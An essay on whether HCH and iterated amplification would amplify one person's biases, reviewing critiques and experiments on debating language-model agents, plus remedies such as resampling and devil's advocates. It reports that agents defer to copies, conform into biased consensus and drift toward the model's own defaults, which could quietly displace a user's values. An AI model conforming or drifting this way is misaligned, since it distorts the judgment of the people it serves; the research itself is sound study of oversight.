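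A slogan can survive as answers pass up the tree, even though it has no aims of its own. If a copy writes, "The ban would hurt some shops, but cities are for people, not cars," the copy who summarises his answer may drop the part about the shops and keep the slogan. One critic of HCH argues that the patterns that last longest are those people restore when a message departs from them slightly. He expects these patterns to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human thinking rather than a strange text that hypnotises its readers. If he is right, a moderate answer might become more familiar and more extreme on its way up.

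Several sets of answers could fit the definition of HCH. Suppose Hugh can consult a table that lists an answer to every possible question, and we record his own answers to those questions in a second table. If the two tables are identical, the answers are self-consistent, meaning each one is what Hugh would say after reading the others. For example, Hugh might think that a ban will work if the public supports it, and that the public will support it if it works. Then a table that answers yes to both questions is self-consistent, and so is a table that answers no to both.

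A reader of Christiano's original post suggested that there could be a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano replied that someone would have to rule out bad solutions, and that he would not count on a method finding the right one by luck.

A tree of fixed depth avoids most of this trouble because the copies at the bottom answer unaided, and their answers determine all the answers above them. Iterated amplification is less safe because, during training, the human relies on a system that has learned from earlier answers. Under the simple formula, this could make a leaning grow. If people multiply whatever they read by 1.2, on a scale from −5 to +5, the self-consistent positions are −5, 0 and +5. Zero is unstable, so even a slight leaning eventually reaches one of the extremes. With a factor of 0.9, only zero is self-consistent, and every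 leaning fades.

### Has anyone argued that the tree would polarize?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and prominent sceptic of Christiano's approach, doubts that good people at every node would make the whole tree good. He compares the tree to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room gives fluent answers that the man doesn't understand, so he can't make them reflect his own tastes. Copies who each see a fragment of a problem might be just as unable to make the final answer reflect their values. Christiano replied that trouble comes from specific pressures in a system, which he hopes to avoid, and not from combining people's work in itself.

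Another of Yudkowsky's objections bears more directly on shared bias. A program that learns Go by playing against itself can improve because the rules determine who won. A program that only thinks for longer, and then trains itself to reach the same conclusions faster, has no outside standard to show whether it is improving or just settling into an opinion. HCH has the same problem on questions such as the car ban. Christiano accepted that the tree could do no better than a person thinking for as long as he liked, but expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky mainly doubted whether the scheme could work at all, and he thought a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things.

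Some defenders say that a tree could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other. This would catch slips and careless reasoning, but critics who share a bias may all approve the same mistake. Writing about how people can supervise AI models more capable than themselves, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confirmation bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. Another safeguard is a manual that tells copies how to break questions down. Wei Dai objected that this seems to rely on researchers noticing every important problem in advance, which the approach was supposed to avoid. A manual would also contain its writers' leanings, and every copy would follow it.

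None of these writers seems to have made the polarization argument directly. The critic who wrote about self-restoring patterns comes closest. He also calls HCH a psychological "monoculture", and imagines a question that needs philosophical progress and a person stuck in an unproductive frame of mind, which every copy inherits. The person interprets all the replies in light of what he already thinks, so whether HCH makes progress depends heavily on luck. A defender of HCH answered that human researchers working without a tree would get stuck in the same way. The critic accepted that this may be true, but thought that uniform copies and short messages could make getting stuck more likely and harder to escape.

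His argument about luck predicts that Hugh's leaning will survive consultation. For that, the leaning only has to keep its strength (a factor of one), but polarization requires it to grow (a factor above one). The argument about self-restoring patterns does suggest that an answer could become more extreme as it passes up the tree, but its author offered it as speculation and did not estimate how much more extreme.

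## What happens when copies of one language model deliberate?

Researchers can't run a tree of human copies, but they can run many agents on one language model. Each agent is a separate conversation that uses the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Two agents that receive the same text start with the same knowledge and habits, as two copies of Hugh would. Iterated amplification also replaces most of the human copies with a trained model, so how these agents behave matters directly for HCH.

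The agents differ from copies of a person in several ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so identical agents can answer the same question differently. When a setting called the temperature is near zero, an agent almost always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely words more often. Researchers also often assign each agent a persona, such as the head of a taxpayers' union who opposes large public spending, so the agent is playing a role rather than copying a person. Many models are agreeable after training, so an agent may give way where Hugh would not. A model also has default opinions, which it gives when nobody has assigned it a view, and an agent playing a sceptic may return to them whatever the others write.

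### Convergence, drift and amplification

These defaults can make a group of agents seem to have polarized when it has not. Suppose a model's default is +4 on Hugh's scale and every agent moves halfway towards it. The table compares this drift with convergence and amplification, for two agents that start in favour of a proposal and two that start against it.

| Kind of movement | Agents starting at +1 and +3 | Agents starting at −1 and −3 |
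|---|---|---|
| Convergence | +2 and +2 | −2 and −2 |
| Drift halfway to a default of +4 | +2.5 and +3.5 | +1.5 and +0.5 |
| Amplification by a factor of 1.5 | +1.5 and +4.5 | −1.5 and −4.5 |

Drift and amplification both raise the supporters' average from +2 to +3. They can be told apart only by the opponents' average, which drift moves to the supporting side and amplification moves further into opposition. Convergence changes neither average. An experiment meant to show that discussion strengthens a leaning therefore needs groups on both sides of an issue, or a control group that answers again without discussion.

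### Six identical judges

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) makes the strongest case for amplification. In one task, six identical agents, either all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4 (two older OpenAI models), judged which of two chatbot answers was better, with one answer from each model. Each judge first chose alone, then saw the other judges' choices and could revise its own, over seven rounds. Okawa repeated this for 148 pairs of answers. She counted a preference for the judges' own model as bias and measured performance against human verdicts.

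In a second task, ten agents running GPT-4.1 Nano each invested an imaginary $10,000 and revised their portfolios after seeing the others'. Bias was measured as the share of the money invested in American companies.

Okawa varied the temperature up to 1.5. At low temperatures, a modest bias in the first round grew into a biased consensus within one or two rounds, and the groups performed worse. At higher temperatures, such as 0.8 or 1.4, the groups were less prone to this. The change was sharp enough that a temperature difference of about 0.1 could matter.

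Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. When GPT-4 judges prefer GPT-4's answers, those answers may be better, and Okawa scored the portfolios on only five weeks of share prices. She also told the agents to revise their answers based on the others' opinions, which encourages conformity. Still, the bias grew from round to round, so the agents' first answers can't explain all of it.

To explain the growth, Okawa adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Let $m_t$ be the average choice in round $t$, where +1 means that every agent picks one option and −1 that every agent picks the other. In simplified form, the next round's average is

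$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{J m_t + h}{T}\right),$$

where $J$ is the combined pull of the other agents' answers, $h$ is the model's own bias and $T$ is the temperature. The function $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and +1. In a very large group, the behaviour changes abruptly when $J/T$ passes 1. Below that point a slight bias stays fairly slight, and above it the same bias can align almost everyone. In groups of three to ten agents, chance blurs the threshold into a gradual change.

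For example, suppose the pull of the others is 1 and the model's own bias is 0.1. Ignoring chance, the formula gives these results.

| Temperature | Chance that an agent alone picks the favoured option | Share that picks it once discussion settles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 55% |
| 1 | 55% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 88% | nearly 100% |

At a temperature of 0.5, discussion turns a 60% preference into near-unanimity. At 0.1, an agent alone picks the favoured option 88% of the time, so most of the agreement exists before the discussion starts. A biased consensus at a very low temperature is therefore weak evidence that discussion had much effect. A choice between two options also doesn't show how strongly an agent favours one, and neither would a vote among Hugh's copies.

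Okawa tested the model on two tasks with no right answer: choosing between the symbols O and I, and deciding whether Jane or John should get the first of two jobs. She could push the agents towards an option by raising the probability of the word for it. As predicted, weak biases grew into near-consensus at low temperatures and faded at high ones.

The GPT models fit this explanation less well. Okawa estimated how strongly each model conformed in the Jane and John task, and the estimates for the GPT models were below zero, meaning that these models tended to move away from the others' answers. In the formula, a negative value weakens a bias. Those agents could still reach a consensus at low temperatures, but only because they share a bias and chance has little effect on their answers.

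Mixing models reduced the problem. Groups of three agents from a single model finished with averages between −0.7 and +0.5, depending on the model and how hard Okawa pushed them, while mixed groups stayed between −0.5 and +0.2. Mixing temperatures helped much less, lowering the bias score in the investment task from 0.918 to 0.898. A tree of copies of one person can't include different people, so it can't use the equivalent of mixing models.

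### A discussion that stayed in the middle

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* follows the French experiment by Moscovici and Zavalloni more closely, and reports no amplification. Four agents running on the same model started with ratings of 0, +1, +2 and +3 on a scale from −3 to +3. They discussed one question until they agreed, then rated it again individually. The researchers tested 24 configurations, using three models and different wordings of the instructions.

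The average moved by −0.09 from its starting point of +1.5, an amplification factor of 0.94. The standard deviation across configurations was 0.56, so the true average shift could plausibly be between about −0.3 and +0.1. That range includes zero but not the French shifts of 0.28 and 0.48 points away from neutral, which were measured on a scale of the same length.

The agents converged. Half of them started between +1 and +2, and 69% of the final ratings were in that range. In preliminary runs with the same starting ratings, the agents agreed on a position 0.58 points closer to the centre than their initial average.

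None of the five rules the researchers added to the agents' profiles clearly increased polarization. Agents who preferred saying what they thought to taking a middle position took 6.2 speaking turns per run instead of 2.5, but their average shifted only 0.09 points more than the baseline. Telling agents that they cared about the question had no clear effect, nor did telling them that it was a matter of fact. The only rule with a clear effect made agents want to avoid delaying the group, and it reduced the shift by 0.23 points.

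The design left limited room for polarization because one agent in four started at the top of the scale. The other three could have moved up, but mostly did not.

The different answer formats may explain part of the conflict with Okawa's results. Agents using a seven-point scale can agree on an intermediate value such as +1.5, but judges who must pick one of two answers have no middle option, so conformity pushes them all to one side. The format can't be the whole explanation, because Okawa's investors could choose any mix of shares and still became more biased towards American ones. Repeated revision may itself have added to the bias, regardless of what the other agents proposed.

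### What would the agents have done alone?

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, separated the effects of discussion from those of repeated questioning. They gave ten agents one-sentence personas and had them discuss subsidies for electric cars for twenty rounds. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. After each round, the agents answered six survey questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from −1 to +1. In a control condition, the agents answered the same surveys without writing statements or reading anyone else's.

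Discussion made almost no difference to the final spread of opinions among Claude Opus 5 agents. The standard deviation of their scores fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 in the control without it, so their opinions converged even when they couldn't persuade each other. Among GPT-4.1 agents, the standard deviation fell from 0.47 to 0.34 with discussion but rose to 0.60 without it, so discussion did bring their opinions closer together.

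Discussion probably didn't cause one shift that looks like ordinary group polarization. When the researchers gave half the agents strongly favourable personas and half strongly hostile ones, the GPT-4.1 supporters moved from +0.67 to +0.91, a factor of about 1.4. But the spread across all ten agents was 0.75 with discussion and 0.85 without it, so the agents that answered without discussion probably moved outwards at least as far. The supporters were also talking to opponents, not just to like-minded agents.

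Discussion, rather than repeated questioning, depolarized Claude Opus 5 agents with equally committed personas. When the agents were questioned repeatedly without discussion, all of them stayed on their assigned side. With discussion, only 60% did, and the spread of their views finished at 0.18 instead of 0.41.

In the setup most like an enclave, each agent named the others it took seriously and then heard only from them. GPT-4.1 agents tended to choose agents that already agreed with them. Their opinions ended further apart (0.44) than when they heard from everyone (0.34), but closer together than when they heard from no one. Listening to like-minded agents seems to have preserved some of their disagreement without adding to it.

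Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also started groups at neutral, and none split into camps. But they mostly use "polarization" to mean such a split, and a whole group could move to one side without splitting. For one model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the formula that usually fitted best was a common drift that pulled every agent towards −0.29, which is mild opposition to the subsidies. Under that formula, two like-minded agents at −0.1 would both become more opposed, and two supporters at +0.1 would become opponents.

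Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, estimated the strength of this kind of drift. They had pairs of agents exchange arguments for five rounds on twelve statements, ranging from the importance of climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent started with an assigned opinion between −2 and +2. If $x$ is an agent's opinion and $y$ is its partner's, the expected shift in a round is

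$$\alpha(y-x) + \beta_1(b-x) + \beta_2(2-x) + \beta_3(y_0-x).$$

The first term pulls an agent toward its partner, and the second pulls it toward $b$, a point that depends on the topic. The third is a tendency to agree with any statement. The fourth applies only to the agent that speaks second and pulls it toward its partner's opening opinion, $y_0$. All four can fade as the conversation goes on.

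Most pairs moved closer together, mainly in the first round, and usually towards a point that depended on the topic. This point was often close to the answer the model gave without an assigned opinion. In all six models, the topic's pull explained more of the movement than any other term. The partner's pull usually came second, though it was as strong as the topic's or stronger in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the two most capable models. Those two also shifted least overall, so their partners looked influential partly because the models' own biases were weak.

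The researchers also asked about each statement in negated form to detect indiscriminate agreement. Agents running on one model, DolphinMixtral, leaned towards agreeing both that Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky and that he is not. Someone who had asked only the first question might have concluded that discussion had made the agents favour Bach more.

If both agents hold the same opinion, $y-x$ is zero, so the formula gives the partner no influence. If they moved together towards a more extreme opinion, the formula would have to count that as one of the biases or as noise. The study is good evidence that drift is strong, but it did not test for amplification among agents that already agree.

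### Deferring to a copy, and erring with it

How much other agents influence an agent also depends on how much it trusts them compared with itself. Trouche and colleagues found that people tend to favour an answer they think is their own, but language-model agents more often favour one they think is another agent's.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied groups of five identical agents. Each agent received its own previous answer and that of one other agent. When the two answers differed, the researchers counted how often the agent switched to the other's answer and how often it kept its own. They then removed the labels that showed whose answer was whose, to test whether the labels had caused any preference for one over the other.

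The labels made agents more deferential in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. The effect was largest for Qwen-32B on medical questions, where agents adopted the other's answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time, compared with 51% and 49% without labels. An even split is reasonable because both answers came from the same model and neither was more likely to be right. Removing the labels also cut the rate at which these agents gave up a right answer for a wrong one by 64%, while the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer fell by only 15%. Both exceptions were with Mistral-7B, whose agents favoured their own answers on school mathematics and, very slightly, on medicine.

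Deference alone doesn't amplify a leaning. Suppose six of ten agents favour a ban, and each copies one other agent at random. On average, six will still favour it. But if each agent sees all the others' choices and follows the majority, all ten will favour it after one round. Okawa's judges saw everyone's choices, which helps explain why her groups could reach a one-sided consensus so quickly. In basic HCH, a copy would see a majority only if he asked several others the same question.

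There is less evidence about whether identical agents make the same mistakes. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) had three agents running Claude Opus answer 42 varied tasks, and independent judges compared their answers. All 756 verdicts were ties. The answer a judge picked as the best of the three beat a single Opus answer about 51% of the time, hardly better than chance. The answer picked from a team of different models did so 81% of the time. However, the effects shrank by more than half when the answers were scored by judges who had not helped select them.

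Three copies were thus about as useful as one for this purpose, which fits an effective number of opinions close to one. But a tie means only that two answers seemed equally good. Two agents could make different but equally serious mistakes, or the judges might have missed small differences. Maryanskyy and colleagues also cite comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between chatbots' answers. Models from the same family tied 34.9% of the time, compared with 28.8% for models from different families. This suggests that shared training makes models more alike, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong on the same questions.

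### How well can a model imitate one person?

A model that imitated Hugh well would be a better substitute for his copies than one with a one-line persona. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such imitations, or "digital twins", of real Americans. They made each twin by giving GPT-4.1 one person's answers to 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and background. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

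The twins' accuracy was 75%, which means their answers were off by a quarter of the scale on average. Random answers scored 63%, and twins given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as the full versions. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only about 0.2, so someone who trusted strangers more than most people did had a twin whose answers were only slightly more likely to show above-average trust.

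The personal information did improve the correlation, on one measure from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy hardly changed, from 89% to 91%. People are also hard to predict by any method. A conventional statistical model given 650 other people's answers to the same question had a correlation below 0.29.

The twins' errors were systematic, though. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures. They also expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and they answered factual questions correctly more often than people did. Peng and colleagues suggest that the underlying model pulls the twins' answers towards its own, much as a topic's default pulled the agents in the experiment by Brockers and colleagues.

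Twins also did worse on political questions and for people whose political views were not moderate, which are the cases that matter most for group polarization. If ten twins of Hugh discussed the car ban and moved towards the middle, GPT-4.1's default position on car bans might be the reason. Repeating the discussion with twins of someone who opposed the ban would help to settle this. If both groups reached the same position, the model's default would be a more likely cause than anything about Hugh or his opponent.

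### What carries over to copies of Hugh

The strongest effect in several of these experiments was that agents drifted from an assigned opinion towards the model's own default. This has no obvious counterpart in a tree of human copies. Hugh's leaning of +2 is already his default, the view he gives when nobody has told him what to think, so this effect would leave his amplification factor at one.

Hugh also probably wouldn't defer to his copies as much as the agents deferred to each other. If he gives his copies' answers the modest weight that people gave to their own unlabelled estimates, a majority would influence him much less than it would influence a Qwen agent.

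The effect of low randomness carries over better to copies of a person, because it depends on how choice probabilities work, not on anything specific to language models. Copies of Hugh who all vote on the same question are like agents at a low temperature, so their unanimity would not be evidence that consultation had strengthened his leaning.

A test of what the tree adds in HCH would also need the silent control, in which Hugh answers after thinking alone for just as long. The test would have to use a tree, because the agents in these discussions all worked on the same question and saw each other's answers, unlike most copies in HCH.

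Drift becomes a risk again if a trained model replaces the copies, as in iterated amplification. Suppose Hugh is at +2, the model's default is −1, and each training cycle moves the answers a tenth of the remaining distance to that default. After ten cycles the answers would be at about +0.05, and Hugh's support for the ban would have almost disappeared without any polarization. Hugh gives new answers in every cycle, which should slow the drift, but he gives them after reading the model's output.

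## How can a harmful shift be recognised and reduced?

Suppose Hugh's support for a ban on cars rises from slight (+2) to strong (+4) after he consults his copies. He may have mistaken repetition of his own opinion for evidence for it, or he may have learned that the ban would work. People consult others partly to change their minds, so a shift isn't an error in itself, and we can't tell whether it is harmful from its size and direction alone.

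### When is a shift a mistake?

Sunstein has warned about polarization for decades, but he accepts that the more extreme view is sometimes better. He thinks polarization probably helped the movement against slavery. Moderate groups are not necessarily right either, since the same pressures can entrench their moderate views, as Sunstein noted in 1999.

Sunstein also defends enclaves. In mixed groups, high-status members tend to speak first and have more influence, while others keep quiet because they lack confidence or fear retribution. When the quieter people talk among themselves, they can develop positions that would have gone unheard in a general debate. His examples include feminism, the civil rights movement, religious conservatism and environmentalism. Such groups also give the rest of society new arguments. But hate groups and cults grow in the same way, so he doesn't think we can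 judge an enclave without looking at what it believes. He wants its members to exchange views at some point with people who disagree.

Only part of this defence applies to a tree of copies. Nobody in the tree outranks Hugh or frightens him, so he could explore a doubt he would never raise at a council meeting. But the tree has no contact with people who disagree unless an outsider examines its answer before acting on it.

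It is even harder to tell whether a shift was an improvement when the question is about values. A popular view in ethics is that people should value what an idealized version of themselves would value, perhaps one with all the relevant information and unlimited time to think. HCH is one way to make that idea precise. A philosopher who once favoured this view now doubts that it gives anyone an authoritative standard, because different ways of idealizing the same person may produce different values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards.

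No neutral fact can settle which version is right, because the idealized person was supposed to provide the standard. Each version would probably approve of the process that produced it, so asking them doesn't help. Adding more checks doesn't help much either, because even if ten copies think for a thousand years while ten more check every step, we can still ask why there weren't a hundred.

The same problem arises if a tree with three levels favours the car ban at +3 and a tree with ten levels opposes it at −1. The philosopher recommends treating such versions as advisers. If hardly any of them would want something, pursuing it is probably a mistake, but where they disagree, the person has to choose which to follow. A test can't make that choice for Hugh, but it can show him whether the tree's answer depends on things he considers irrelevant, such as the order in which he read the facts.

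### Measuring amplification

Researchers could try the following test on a tree of language-model agents that stand in for Hugh's copies. Hugh first rates many proposals without help, including some he supports and some he opposes, and repeats the ratings on several occasions. Trees of increasing depth then consider the same proposals. For each depth, the researchers fit a line to the results:

$$\text{final leaning} = a + b \times \text{initial leaning}.$$

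The slope $b$ estimates the amplification factor across all questions. If it is above 1, consultation strengthens leanings on both sides. The constant $a$ is the drift, a shift in one direction that occurs whatever Hugh first thought. Here is an example with four proposals.

| Proposal | Hugh alone | After consulting the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Wider pavements | +3 | +3.9 |
| More bus lanes | +1 | +1.5 |
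| A charge for driving into the centre | −1 | −0.9 |
| A ban on daytime deliveries | −3 | −3.3 |

These figures fit a line with a slope of 1.2 and a drift of +0.3. Hugh's support for bus lanes has grown by half, and his opposition to the charge has weakened slightly. The same two influences explain both changes, so looking at one proposal at a time would be misleading.

The drift can be interpreted only if a positive number always means support for action by the council. The researchers should also ask some questions in negated form, in case the copies tend to agree with any statement. And they should avoid proposals that Hugh already rates near the top of the scale, because his rating would have little room to rise.

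Comparing trees of different depths would show whether the slope keeps growing with every level or soon stops growing, as it would if each copy also gave weight to his own starting view. The two patterns are hard to tell apart after two or three levels, so the test needs some deep trees.

Hugh's initial ratings will also contain some noise. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) assumes that when a person answers the same question twice, only the random part of his error changes. In this test, the stable part of Hugh's answers is the leaning we want to measure, and the random part makes the slope too shallow. Some of his +4 ratings will be for proposals he normally rates +3 but felt unusually keen on that day, and the tree will tend to respond to his usual +3.

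If his true leanings have variance $V$ across the questions, the noise in a single rating has variance $N$, and he rates each proposal on $k$ separate occasions, the slope we should expect to see is

$$b \times \frac{V}{V + N/k}.$$

In the example, $V$ is 5. Suppose $N$ is 1.25, so a single rating is typically off by about 1.1 points. With one rating per proposal, the true slope of 1.2 will appear as 0.96, and real amplification will look like slight depolarization. With the average of five ratings, the slope will appear as 1.14.

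The researchers could also correct the slope by dividing it by the correlation between Hugh's ratings on two occasions, which estimates the fraction in the formula for a single rating. Here the correlation would be about 0.8, so the slope of 0.96 would become 1.2. But if Hugh remembers his earlier ratings and repeats them, the correlation will be too high and the correction too small. The calculation also assumes that the copies don't share the passing mood he was in when he gave his ratings.

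### What to compare the tree with

A slope above 1 wouldn't show that the copies caused the shift, because people can become more extreme by thinking alone. In the first control, Hugh works on the same questions alone for as long as he would have spent consulting. If his slope is 1.15 alone and 1.2 with the tree, consultation has raised it by only about 4%. This control matches only Hugh's own time, because no single person could match the total labour of his copies in a large tree.

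The second control is a tree of different people with Hugh at the top. If its slope is the same as that of the tree of copies, the copies' similarity probably isn't the cause. Two such trees would be better, one with strangers who share Hugh's leanings and one with a random sample. Like-minded strangers might amplify his leanings more than copies do, because they know arguments he hasn't heard.

In the third control, the researchers nudge Hugh to start from the opposite side. They could give him a one-sided article about struggling shops, check that his unaided view of the car ban has moved from +2 to −1, and then let him consult copies of his nudged self. If the first tree finishes at +3 and the second at −1.5, each has magnified its starting view. If both finish near +1, reflection has led to the same view from both starting points. That is some reason to trust the view, though both trees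 could still share a mistake that the article didn't affect.

An article also gives Hugh new information, so the two trees would differ in information as well as starting point. A cleaner nudge would present the same facts in a different order. Hugh could hardly defend an answer that depended on whether he read about the shops or the air pollution first.

### Changing what gets passed on

*Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best experimental evidence on reducing amplification. Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. They earned money for right answers, and some also earned a little for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. This bonus gave them no reason to lie, but it made them more likely to see that colour as more common.

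Some people worked alone. Others were in networks where each wave of eight saw how the previous eight had judged the same number of dots. Each wave was made up of new people, so the design is more like the levels of a tree than an ordinary discussion is. The table shows how often participants chose the colour they were paid for. An unbiased person would do so half the time.

| Experiment | Alone | Ordinary network | Network with resampling |
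|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2,400 people | 56.2% | 61.8% | not tested |
| Second, 2,464 people | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Third, 960 people, with more biased people's judgements passed on more often | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

The ordinary networks multiplied the bias, measured from 50%, by about 1.9, 1.7 and 2.8. They also made people more accurate. In the first experiment, paid participants were right 60.8% of the time alone and 64.6% of the time in a network. A tree could also give Hugh better answers on average while exaggerating his bias, so checking accuracy alone would not be enough.

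Hardy and colleagues explain the amplification with a model in which people take others' judgements at face value. If $k$ of the previous eight people chose the paid colour, and the dots themselves are uninformative, the log odds that the next person chooses it are

$$\alpha(k-4) + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the pull of the others' judgements and $\beta$ is the person's own bias. Their estimate of $\alpha$ in the first experiment was 0.232, and their estimate of $\beta$ for people working alone was 0.268. Ignoring chance, these figures imply that the first wave chooses the paid colour 57% of the time, the second 60% and the third 61%, after which the share levels off at 62%. The bias compounds, but only briefly, because each new person brings a judgement of his own.

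Their remedy, resampling, changes which judgements people see. An algorithm estimates each person's bias and weights each of their judgements by the probability that an unbiased person would make it, divided by the probability that this person would. It then uses those weights to draw a new set of eight judgements. Suppose everyone in a wave picks green 60% of the time when an unbiased person would pick it 50% of the time. Each green judgement gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and each blue one 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. If six people chose green and two chose blue, the next wave will see about 5.3 green judgements on average instead of 6.

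In the second experiment, resampling removed most of the amplification and had no detectable effect on accuracy, which was 62.1% with it and 63.0% without. But it works by promoting minority judgements that already exist, so if eight copies of Hugh all favour the ban, there is no opposing judgement to promote. Hardy and colleagues also warn that adjusting what people see may change their beliefs less on complex topics tied to their identity.

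The algorithm also needs a target. Hardy and colleagues could set it at zero bias because they had paid half the participants for each colour. On the car ban, a target of zero would erase Hugh's own values along with any exaggeration. His average unaided leaning would be a better target, because the algorithm would then remove only what the tree had added. That target would also preserve his mistakes, though, and could suppress a shift he had good reason to make.

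A simpler remedy is for Hugh to count each argument once, however many copies send it. Earlier arithmetic suggested that this could largely correct a one-sided memory if enough copies replied. Nobody seems to have tested the rule directly on opinions, although a hint helped people stop double-counting a source in Enke and Zimmermann's number game. The rule takes little effort, but somebody has to decide when two arguments are the same. If Hugh decides, he may count "shops will lose customers" and "deliveries will cost more" as one argument but "quieter streets" and "safer streets" as two.

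### Asking for the other side

Hugh could also ask a copy to argue against him. Herzog and Hertwig tested a version of this within one person and called it dialectical bootstrapping. They asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events. About half then assumed that their first guess was wrong, thought of reasons why, considered whether it was too early or too late, and guessed again. The others made a second guess without these steps.

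Averaging each student's two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for those who had argued with themselves and by 0.3 points for those who had not. Averaging with another student's guess improved it by 7.1 points. Accuracy fell for 12 of the 50 students who used the method.

The second guess can help even if it is worse than the first. If the high street carries 400 cars an hour and Hugh first guesses 500, averaging will bring him closer to the truth as long as his second guess is between 100 and 500. A second guess on the other side of the truth can be up to three times as far off as the first and still improve the estimate. So an opposing case can be useful even when it is weaker than the original, provided that Hugh averages the two estimates instead of choosing the one he prefers.

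The wording of the request matters, though. Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine studies with 8,465 people, reported in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*. Some participants had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again, which made them more likely to give a second guess that was even more extreme in the same direction. When the true answer was not extreme, averaging the two guesses helped less, and sometimes it didn't help or reduced accuracy. Herzog and Hertwig's students also had to consider whether their first guess was too high or too low, but they didn't have to record an answer. Hugh should probably ask a copy which assumptions might be wrong, and avoid asking whether he is too keen on the ban or not keen enough.

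These experiments concern estimates with true answers. Research on opinions offers less support for asking someone to argue the opposing side. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, describes one experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum and read arguments that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one member argued for a high sum. Participants learned either that this was her real opinion or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

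Her arguments were identical in both cases, but people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position. A copy arguing against the ban at Hugh's request might therefore leave him more convinced of it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate helps more when people know what she really thinks. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed possible solutions. The advocate's real view was unknown to the group, opposed to her assigned position, or the same as it. None of the three versions worked as well as sincere dissent, even the one in which everyone knew that the advocate believed what she was arguing. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently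 with someone playing a role because they can't hope to persuade her.

Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, describes the research on devil's advocates as mixed, with some signs that they help. Nemeth's experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions, but not whether anyone's opinion became more extreme or more accurate.

The two lines of research contradict each other less than they seem to, because their methods differed. Herzog and Hertwig's students had to find the opposing reasons themselves, and the researchers averaged their estimates, whereas Nemeth's participants read someone else's case and were free to rebut it. Hugh would do better to ask for estimates he can average or facts he can check than for a speech against the ban.

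A tree might also produce sincere dissent. A copy who spends a day reading about struggling shops may come to oppose the ban himself, rather than just playing the part of an opponent. Hugh could give different copies different material to read first and see who changes his mind. But whoever chooses the material has a large influence on which dissenters appear. Hugh may also dismiss a copy's change of mind if he knows the reading list was meant to cause it.

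### Bringing in outsiders

Outside material can supply facts and objections that no copy of Hugh would think of. The most promising evidence comes from Fishkin's deliberative polls. Sunstein reports that in an English poll on crime, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was effective fell from 57% to 38%, and the share who thought stiffer sentences were effective fell from 78% to 65%. But these participants also met people who disagreed with them, and neutral information alone did not prevent polarization among Finns who freely discussed the Swedish language.

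Even balanced material can push opinion one way. Sunstein suggests that giving equal space to both sides tends to turn large majorities into small ones. This helps if the majority was wrong, but it would also weaken support for a sound opinion. The polls didn't always have this effect. For example, support for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70% to 85%.

Someone also has to decide what counts as balance. No one has time to consider every view, and Sunstein thinks some are too implausible to include. He argues that we can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing which is right. This seems true of a car ban, where the shopkeepers and the cyclists both deserve a hearing. If every copy reads the same briefing, however, the briefing author's blind spots will affect the whole tree.

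Including other people is probably the most effective remedy. Students benefited more from another student's guess than from their own second attempt, and Finnish opponents of immigration moved much further towards the middle in mixed groups than among themselves. Even one outsider may make a difference. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenger can free others to think differently even if he is wrong. This is relevant to copies of Hugh because they will be unanimous more often than any jury.

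But a mixed tree defeats one purpose of HCH, which was to define a single person's enlightened judgment. If a shopkeeper and a cyclist answer half the questions, their values will affect the verdict, and it will be hard to say whose considered opinion it is.

Hugh could limit this problem by using outsiders only for facts and objections and making the final judgment himself. He would still depend on which facts they chose to mention, and he would interpret their objections with the same habits of mind as before. The answer would remain his own, but so would some of his bias. If he gave the outsiders more weight to correct that bias, the answer would be less his own.
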